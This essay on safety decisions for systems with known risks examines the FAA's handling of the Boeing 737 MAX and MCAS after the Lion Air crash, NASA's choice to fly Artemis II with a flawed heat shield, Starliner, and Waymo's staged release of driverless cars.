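Since no test program could fly enough hours to demonstrate such a rate, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If one false reading could bring down the aircraft, the design would miss the target by a factor of 10,000. If a crash required two independent sensors to give false readings in the same hour, the rate would be one in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. Engineers may also count on the pilots to cope with a false reading, but even if only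 one crew in 100 failed to do so, the single-sensor design would crash 100 times too often. A manufacturer that wants to use one sensor therefore has to argue that its failure wouldn't be catastrophic.

Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA's main tool is the **airworthiness directive**, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. A directive can require airlines to inspect or replace parts, install new software or change the pilots' procedures. It can also require them to stop flying the aircraft until they have done this. In an emergency, the FAA can issue a directive without first asking for public comment.

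### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because its engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in hard maneuvers, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2022). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, meaning that the nose pointed well above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

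The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system* describes how Boeing had assessed this risk. Boeing's pilots tested a single nose-down movement in a simulator and recovered by pulling back on the column. They did not face a failed sensor together with the many warnings it sets off. Boeing also used what HeraldNet calls "questionable math" to put MCAS in a lower risk class.

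*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer in 2016 without redoing its failure analysis. Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

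Boeing had already left another known fault in service. Every MAX was supposed to alert the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. According to the committee, Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash.

### The first crash and the directive

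On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had had the same fault on a flight the day before, and the crew of that flight had recovered.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, a day after Boeing sent airlines a similar bulletin. The agency warned that a false reading from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and that the aircraft might hit the ground. If the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine listed signs appeared, pilots were to follow the existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it.

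The directive did not mention MCAS. An FAA draft had named it, but the agency removed the name because it didn't appear in the pilots' documents and might confuse pilots in an emergency. It was missing from those documents because Boeing had asked in 2016 to leave it out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing sent airlines a technical description of MCAS on 10 November, after many of them had asked for one.

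On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official estimated that new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA later planned on July 2019 for the software.

### Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet

On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes TARAM as a process the FAA uses to calculate the risk from safety problems in aircraft already in service, identify unsafe conditions and choose corrective action.

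The analysts assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that, with the directive in force, one crew in 100 would fail to handle a false MCAS activation. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. Without a software fix, they projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian, a Washington state newspaper. The FAA has to issue at least a directive when the projected number of crashes exceeds 0.02. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which means a crash about every two years. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives 45 years, which means a crash about every three years.

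At a U.S. House hearing in December 2019, committee chair Peter DeFazio compared the projection with the one-in-a-billion standard. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 432 million hours. A failure that just met the standard would cause about 0.4 crashes over that period, so the FAA's projection was about 36 times what the standard allows.

This total was enough to show that the aircraft needed a fix, but whether airlines could keep flying it until July depended on the risk over about eight months in a much smaller fleet. The FAA's inputs allow a rough estimate of that risk. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft log 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes means one per 9,400 aircraft-years. At the rate Boeing was delivering aircraft, the fleet would average perhaps 375 over the eight months, which gives 250 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes is then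 0.027, or about a 1 in 37 chance of a crash.

A regulator could at least debate whether to accept a risk of that size. Grounding the fleet would disrupt dozens of airlines, and the directive might make pilots better prepared than the Lion Air crew had been. Critics who quote the 15 crashes as though the FAA had accepted all of them confuse the two periods.

But the lower figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. At that rate, the FAA's projection of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 false activations, or one per 94 aircraft-years, so the agency should have expected two or three before the new software arrived. The table shows how the risk changes if more crews fail.

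| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in eight months | Chance of at least one crash in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.027 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.3 | 74% |

These numbers are approximate. If the aircraft joined the fleet gradually over the 30 years, the total flying would be lower and the risk per aircraft about twice as high. Using a 45-year life would cut the risk by a third. The assumption about crews matters far more than either change.

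### Could the pilots be relied on?

The figure of one crew in 100 was a judgment. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for another TARAM analysis he had to estimate how often pilots would respond wrongly. The FAA pilots he consulted gave very different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100. He said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative".

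By December 2018 two crews had encountered the MCAS fault in service, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 fails to handle it, the chance of seeing any failure in two attempts is about 2%. The FAA could reply that both flights came before the directive, and that the fault would have received less attention if nobody had crashed. Even so, the two flights provided no evidence for a 99% success rate.

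Boeing had a more direct warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about this test.

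The four-second assumption was also poorly suited to a real sensor failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticized Boeing for ignoring the effect of several alarms at once, including a violently shaking control column. The committee cites a 2016 dissertation that found pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It gave pilots a long list of symptoms, which differed from those of the runaway stabilizer they had trained for, but it did not explain how MCAS worked or require training on it. A document in the Senate Commerce Committee's files alleges that nobody had properly validated the procedures before they went to the FAA for the directive.

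A simulator trial would have been an inexpensive way to check. By the 3/n rule, about 300 crews would have to recover without a failure to support the claim that no more than one crew in 100 would fail. But ten ordinary airline crews would probably have been enough to expose a serious problem. If a third of crews failed, the chance of all ten recovering would be less than 2%. Boeing and the FAA did test the redesigned aircraft with airline crews in simulators before it returned to service.

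On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew had switched off the electric trim, as the checklist required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the hand wheel much harder to turn. Shortly before the final dive, the crew used the electric trim again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

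DeFazio counted three crews that had encountered the fault, one of which survived. The only crew known to have encountered it after the directive did not survive. The fleet flew roughly 106 aircraft-years between the directive and the second crash, and the FAA's inputs imply about one false activation in that time. One event can't establish a rate, but it is consistent with the FAA having estimated sensor faults fairly accurately and having been far too optimistic about how well crews would handle them.

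### The FAA's and Boeing's defense

Steve Dickson, who took charge of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision at the 2019 hearing. According to Aerospace America (2019), he said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" through the directive. The FAA later told the House that TARAM is only one of its tools and that it would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting. It had decided on a design change before the analysis was complete. FlightGlobal reported Dickson as saying that the FAA used the analysis to decide how quickly to require the fix. According to Fox Business, an FAA spokesman said such analyses often overstate the risk as a precaution.

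Boeing said that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the software followed from both. This agreement is evidence that the two organizations followed the process, but it isn't strong evidence that the risk was low, because two analyses that rely on the same mistaken assumption about crews will make the same error.

Dickson also said at the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In a later written answer, he acknowledged that after the crash the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Investigators were still examining the other causes, including maintenance and the crew's actions, but the agency knew enough about this one to order a redesign.

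The committee most strongly criticized the reliance on pilots. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, confirmed to committee staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait, explaining that "pilots are part of the system". He didn't know the details of the December analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), an international panel of regulators, instead recommended removing hazards through design and depending as little as possible on pilots.

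Short of grounding the fleet, the FAA could also have required simulator training or asked Boeing to stop delivering aircraft until the fix was ready. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. If deliveries had stopped when the FAA issued its directive, the fleet would have flown about a quarter fewer aircraft-years before the second crash. In January, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS from written material alone. The FAA doubted that this was enough but agreed to evaluate the proposal, and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

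### Three days in March

The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March, China, Britain, Australia and several others had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other, and they matched. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the flaps were up, the condition in which MCAS operates. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they had to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m. on 13 March.

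The FAA took three days to ground the MAX, far less than the years the FDA took to withdraw Makena, but the FAA's delay is harder to justify. It already knew of a fault that could destroy the aircraft, and a second new MAX had just crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA still waited for evidence that the MAX was dangerous, while foreign regulators grounded it until someone could show that it was safe. The FAA's November directive set no condition for grounding the fleet. If the agency had decided in advance to do so after a second unexplained loss of control, it wouldn't have had to decide that week whether the MAX had to be proven safe or proven dangerous.

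### The repair and the review of TARAM

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, almost two years after Boeing's estimate of six weeks. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises, and a limit on stabilizer movement leaves pilots enough control to recover with the column alone. The FAA's review also found wiring that broke the separation rules and a rare computer failure that again required pilots to react quickly. Before the MAX could carry passengers in the US, airlines had to make the design changes and test both sensors on each aircraft, and their pilots had to complete special training.

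Congress also ordered an independent review of TARAM, which the National Academies published in 2022 with 13 recommendations. The reviewers asked the FAA to account for uncertainty in the inputs, measure how crews perform in a wide range of conditions, and get independent reviews of analyses of serious incidents. They also recommended more staff expertise, because the FAA had only one recognized TARAM expert and no formal training course. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* puts the deadlines for the recommendations at six to 18 months. The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, so they could not say exactly where it went wrong.

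The FAA said in 2022 that it was reviewing the recommendations, and Jones had heard from former colleagues that it was setting up a group to improve its TARAM analyses. Its later rule changes mostly concern design and manufacture. In April 2024 it required aircraft makers to run safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Dickson had called the lack of these systems a weakness in 2019. In August 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309, which now states explicitly that a catastrophic failure must not result from any single failure. These rules should make another MCAS less likely, but they don't specify how long an aircraft with a known fault may keep flying.

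### Two faster corrections

The FAA acted more quickly after a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, before investigators had established why it came off. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once it passed. The decision was easier than in 2018 because mechanics could find and correct the problem one aircraft at a time.

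In November 2025 regulators ordered a fix for a much larger fleet. A JetBlue Airbus A320 had pitched down without a command on 30 October, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to correct the problem before carrying passengers again. Airbus estimated that it affected about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most needed only a rollback to the previous software, which took a few hours, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix. The correction was fast, but the fleet had already flown for four weeks while Airbus looked for the cause.

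Boeing couldn't correct the MAX that way because MCAS was new to the aircraft, so there was no earlier, safer version to reinstall. Without MCAS, the MAX did not meet the rules on how the controls must feel. Until Boeing finished the new software, the FAA could only ground the fleet or keep relying on the pilots.

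## A crewed spacecraft flown with a flawed heat shield: Artemis II

Unlike the FAA with the 737 MAX, NASA could study its problem while nobody was flying. In December 2022 its Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon, with pieces missing from its heat shield. NASA took two years to announce the cause. It then decided to send four astronauts around the Moon behind a shield with the same flaw, and to protect them by changing the capsule's path through the atmosphere. The crew couldn't replace the shield in flight, so the decision depended on what NASA could find out before launch. The astronauts landed safely on 10 April 2026.

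### What Artemis I revealed

Orion returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles per hour, and its heat shield must withstand temperatures of up to 5,000°F. The shield is 16.5 feet across and consists of 186 blocks of a material called Avcoat, bonded to a composite base. As the Avcoat heats up, its surface chars and erodes, which carries heat away from the capsule. The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but packed into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*.

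Engineers expected the char on Artemis I's heat shield to wear away gradually. Instead, chunks broke off in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were over an inch deep, according to a news report on the German site *Raumfahrt*, and the shield's blocks are only about 1.5 inches thick. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) listed the shield among the problems that posed significant risks to a crew and recommended that NASA make sure it understood the root cause before launching Artemis II. The public first saw close-up photographs of the damage in that audit, nearly a year and a half after the flight.

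In December 2024 NASA announced that trapped gas had cracked the Artemis I heat shield. The capsule had made a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising out of it before its final descent. The heating eased between the dips, so the shield's Avcoat formed char more slowly but kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, and pressure built up until the outer layer cracked and pieces came off.

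Before Artemis I, engineers ran more than 1,000 tests of the shield materials in arc jets, which blast a sample with extremely hot gas. They missed the problem because they tested the skip entry at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. The extra heat quickly formed a permeable char that let gas escape from the material, so the hotter tests damaged it less than the flight did. A 2019 test showed hints of the damage, but NASA officials say the result was ambiguous.

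### The options

Technicians installed the Artemis II heat shield on its capsule in June 2023, while NASA was still investigating what had damaged the previous one. Making a replacement would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, according to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026).

NASA also considered using the capsule intended for Artemis III, which had a more permeable heat shield, but decided against it. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, said in an interview for *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) that a swap would have required too many changes to both capsules. The Artemis III capsule had docking equipment that Artemis II didn't need, and engineers could not add that equipment to the Artemis II capsule.

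NASA could also have kept the crew in low Earth orbit, which would have tested the life support without putting much stress on the shield. Or it could have sent a second uncrewed capsule around the Moon. This would have tested a new re-entry path without risking lives, but it would have used up another rocket on a program that was already years late. Critics of the eventual decision objected most to the lack of such an uncrewed test.

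Replacing the shield would have removed a known flaw, but it was not clearly safer, because the more permeable material had never flown and experience with the old shield had shown how much ground tests can miss. In December 2024 NASA chose to keep the installed shield and change the reentry path.

### The flight rationale

A **flight rationale** is NASA's documented argument that a mission is safe to fly. It is much like a safety case but covers a particular flight. For Artemis II, NASA had to show that it knew why the shield had cracked, that the new path would prevent most of the cracking, and that the crew would survive even if those conclusions were wrong.

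The evidence for the cause was good. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the Artemis I shield and ran 121 tests in eight campaigns. They found that a few areas of the shield had been permeable before the flight, and none of them had cracked. They also reproduced the cracking in an improved arc jet and tested a block that was half permeable and half impermeable. An independent panel led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed with the explanation.

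The new path was steeper and shorter, which cut the heating time from 14 minutes to eight. The capsule would get somewhat hotter than on Artemis I for a couple of minutes, but it would spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. But it could no longer fly as far to avoid bad weather at the landing site (Fortune, 2026). Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that some char loss was still likely, but less than on Artemis I.

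NASA also argued that a crew aboard Artemis I would have been safe, because the composite layer under the Avcoat can take 500°F and reached only 160°F on that flight.

Engineers also ran what they called "what if we're wrong" tests, in case the argument about the path was wrong and large pieces of the shield came off completely. They heated samples of the bare composite base for between ten seconds and ten minutes, with the longest tests lasting longer than the planned re-entry heating. They concluded that the capsule would hold together, protect the crew and still float. The tests strengthened the rationale because they didn't depend on NASA having understood the cracking.

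### The January 2026 review

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025, a few weeks before the earliest launch date. On 8 January he brought the engineers together with Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, two former shuttle astronauts who knew heat shields and had doubts about this one. He also invited two reporters, including Berger. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting could help explain that decision but was unlikely to change it.

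Olivas had followed the investigation since late 2023. A few weeks before the meeting, he had told reporters he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. His remaining doubts included the pieces that had come off very early in the Artemis I re-entry. After hearing what the engineers had done since the independent review, he said he would fly. The Artemis II crew had changed their minds in a similar way.

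Camarda stayed opposed and told Berger that he would "never be happy accepting a workaround". Berger thought Camarda had softened by the end of the meeting, but Camarda denied this, according to Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) sets out his objections at length. He complains that NASA did not let him present his case and gave him one day to read hundreds of pages.

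Camarda's main technical objection is to a computer model called the Crack Indicator Tool. Engineers calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches wide. It estimates when a crack will start, but not how the crack grows or when a piece breaks off a curved shield 16.5 feet across. He adds that the permeability of Avcoat can vary more than a thousandfold within a single block, which makes the gas pressure very hard to predict. He concludes that NASA had no basis for calling its results conservative.

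Camarda also argued that the new path addressed the wrong part of the re-entry. He cited a NASA chart showing that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first four minutes, before the lull that NASA blamed. He said the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first one, so it should have been more likely to crack. He dismissed the tests of the bare composite as a last-minute "Hail Mary".

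Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who took no part in NASA's investigation, told Scientific American that a safe return was probable, but that the risk of a heat shield failure was from "one out of five to one out of 50". The article gives no calculation behind this range. Pope was estimating the chance that the shield would fail, which wouldn't necessarily kill the crew. If the structure underneath saved the crew in nine out of ten such failures, the chance of losing them would be between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500. The risk to the crew therefore depended heavily on whether the tests of the bare composite were realistic.

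### What the inspection found

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down off San Diego nine days later. Navy divers photographed the shield in the water, and NASA (2026) reported that char loss was much lower than on Artemis I. After a fuller inspection, NASA reported in October that char had come off in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Engineers began cutting samples and taking X-rays in August, and that work continues.

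This result counts against Camarda's claim that the new path would make little difference. According to Berger, the two re-entries were planned to be similar for the first two and a half minutes. If early losses had continued at the Artemis I rate, Artemis II should have lost char in around 40 places, and more if its shield really was more likely to crack. (This is approximate, because Camarda's percentage covers only the larger pieces.)

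His criticism of the model is harder to dismiss, because a change can work even if engineers can't fully predict its effects. Also, if so much of the first shield came off before the lull, the trapped gas must have built up earlier than NASA's public account suggests. Aircraft filmed the Artemis II re-entry, and NASA expects the images to show when the few losses occurred.

### How little one safe flight proves

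Without the inspection, the safe landing would have been weak evidence. Take the two ends of Pope's range and suppose that, before launch, someone thought them equally likely to be the true failure rate. A safe flight has a 98% chance of happening if the rate is 1 in 50, and an 80% chance if it is 1 in 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the lower rate after a safe flight is:

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55

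So a success raises belief in the safer figure only from 50% to 55%. The table shows how slowly that belief changes with more flights, and how much more slowly when both candidate rates are low.

| Safe flights in a row | Belief in 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 5 | Belief in 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 52% |
| 15 | 95% | 57% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 71% |

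An uncrewed flight that landed safely would have changed these numbers by the same amount. The better reason to fly one was that engineers could have inspected the shield afterwards and learned, before anyone's life depended on it, that the new path reduced the damage about tenfold.

Even the inspection covers only one shield on one re-entry. It is strong evidence that the new path reduces cracking, but we can't tell from it how often a shield like this would fail badly. Camarda and Pope had both thought the crew would probably survive, so the landing didn't prove them wrong about the risk.

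### Normalization of deviance

NASA has wrongly treated safe flights as evidence of safety before. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the **normalization of deviance**. Engineers see a part behave in a way its design doesn't allow. When nothing terrible happens, they accept that behavior as an ordinary risk, and later accept slightly worse behavior because it is close to what they have already accepted. In Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives.

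Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of Challenger's booster rockets against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. They worked out how much a ring could erode and still seal, and the shuttles kept flying. Over the following years they found more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm that it was tolerable. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because cold rubber seals poorly. NASA managers disputed this advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. A joint leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

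Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. According to TechSpot, Camarda compared NASA's early estimate of the shuttle's catastrophic failure rate, 1 in 100,000, with the actual record of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 67. Even at a rate of 1 in 67, the first 24 flights had a 70% chance of all returning safely. NASA should therefore have expected a good record before Challenger even if the shuttle was dangerous.

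The second loss followed a similar pattern. The shuttle's external tank was not supposed to shed anything that could damage the orbiter, but insulating foam came off on most flights, and managers began to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole made by the foam, and another seven astronauts died. The accident investigators drew heavily on Vaughan's work.

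Camarda, who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, says NASA did the same thing with Orion. He has a point about the early years. Engineers moved on after the 2019 test, although it showed signs of the later damage. In March 2023, before anyone knew why the shield had cracked, Hu told reporters there was "a significant amount of margin leftover". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, objected to this kind of reasoning about the O-rings. He argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that engineers didn't understand the joint, and they could not count the part that was left as a safety margin.

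The charge fits the decision to fly Artemis II much less well. NASA kept astronauts off Orion for more than three years after the damage, whereas the shuttle kept flying with eroded O-rings. NASA also looked for a cause, changed the conditions that produced the cracking, and ordered a different material for later shields. Supporters of the flight did not pretend that the shield was normal. Olivas called it "a deviant heat shield" in a CNN report carried by KEYT, but still supported the mission.

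After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint because launching only in warm weather would not have been good enough. Camarda argues that Orion's new re-entry path is the same kind of workaround. But a workaround that is inadequate for a hundred flights may be acceptable for one. If NASA had waited for a warm day in January 1986, Challenger would probably have survived that launch, though the joint would still have needed a redesign. With Orion, NASA used the workaround once and changed the shield for the next mission.

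Critics of Artemis II are more convincing when they blame schedule pressure than when they blame normalization. NASA installed the shield before it knew what was wrong with the design, so by the time it had to choose, every alternative had become slower and more expensive. The inspector general had warned in 2024 that assembling the rocket and capsule too early could add costs and delays.

### Starliner

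In the summer of 2024, while it was still investigating Orion, NASA made the opposite decision about another spacecraft. Boeing's Starliner had taken two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June for a test flight of about eight days. It leaked helium on the way, and five of its 28 maneuvering thrusters failed as it approached the station, though four recovered. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but engineers could not confidently predict how the thrusters would perform on the way home.

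Boeing believed its Starliner capsule was safe enough to carry the crew. NASA decided in August to bring it back empty, and Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator at the time, referred to the lost shuttles when he explained why. Starliner landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station until March 2025 and came home in a SpaceX capsule.

Starliner's safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, just as Orion's doesn't show that its heat shield was safe. NASA had less evidence about Starliner's thrusters than it later had about the heat shield. It had only weeks to test the thrusters, and the faulty parts were in a section of the spacecraft that burns up on re-entry, so nobody could examine them afterwards.

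Caution would also have had very different consequences for the two missions. Wilmore and Williams could wait on the station for another spacecraft, and NASA still got to see how Starliner performed on its return. No other spacecraft could take the Artemis II crew around the Moon, but they could wait safely on Earth, so by flying them NASA mainly avoided delay and expense. That makes the decision harder to defend than Starliner's, which is why the strength of the flight rationale mattered so much.

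### The later shields

For Artemis III, NASA changed how it makes the Avcoat blocks so that they are more uniform and consistently permeable. Technicians attached the new shield to its capsule in July 2026. In Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*, Pope calls the change "an acknowledgement that there's a known risk" in the old design. NASA would probably not dispute that, since its officials said at the January meeting that they would have designed the Artemis II shield differently had they known earlier what they knew by then.

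NASA has not yet proven the new material in flight. Artemis III, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there has to lose only about half as much energy as one returning from the Moon. Under the current schedule, the more permeable shield will make its first return from the Moon in 2028 on Artemis IV, with astronauts on board.

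## Driverless cars released city by city: Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had 4,488 vehicles by November 2026. NASA had one crewed flight to get right, whereas Waymo's cars meet similar situations thousands of times a day, and the company can change the software in all of them within days or weeks. Waymo has therefore released its cars in steps, adding cities, types of road and software versions one at a time and fixing faults as they came to light.

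### The miles needed to prove a car safe

In 2016, before any such service existed, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* whether a company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

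The figure is also a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during testing. If the cars had about the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release, and that regulators should write rules designed to change with the technology.

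Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But it could only build a fleet that large by releasing its cars.

### The cost of waiting

Even if nobody can prove driverless cars safe in advance, a regulator might still require them to be much safer than human drivers before release. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, estimated the consequences of waiting for that margin. They compared releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they used 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved.

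Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and never saved fewer over 30 years. The possible savings were in the hundreds of thousands of lives (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*). In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. A car that is 10% safer than human drivers saves lives as soon as it is released, so waiting can save more lives only if early release slows later progress. Kalra and Groves assumed the opposite, that cars improve faster once they are on the road.

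The size of the result also depends on that assumption. A US safety official quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* put road deaths at 35,200 a year. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 of those deaths. If cars that were 90% safer did half of it, they would prevent nearly 16,000. Most of the benefit of early release comes from reaching the later stage sooner, so a company that releases early but learns little would save far fewer lives.

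Early release could also backfire. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public anger after a crash might stop the industry and postpone the large savings.

A more awkward problem is that someone has to know the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 22 billion miles of driving, or roughly a century at Waymo's 2026 pace. A company that wants to follow the early-release policy has to rely on other evidence, such as injuries, minor crashes and simulations.

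### Absence of unreasonable risk

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Waymo, describe how the company combines such evidence. Industry standards and regulators define safety in automated driving as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition accepts that some risk will remain, but doesn't specify how much is unreasonable. To decide, Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

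| Group | Criteria | Example of what reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | The likelihood and worst plausible harm of each component failure |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity |
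| Known problems and their correction | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether engineers have resolved serious open issues on time |

To test collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out. They compare the outcome with how a reference model would respond, for instance a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. This is a harder test than comparison with average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving.

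Waymo instead judges predicted collision risk against a human benchmark, combining data from real crashes with simulations of how near misses could have ended. To assess impeded progress, reviewers count the times a car stops for no good reason or gets stranded. A car that stops too readily may rarely hit anything but can still hold up traffic or cause someone else to crash.

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues argue that reviewers have to weigh average crash rates and behavior in single events together. No criterion formally outranks the others, although they say a single event has blocked a release. They publish no pass marks. They think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling what to measure.

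### Who approves a release

At Waymo, each evaluation method has an owner who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

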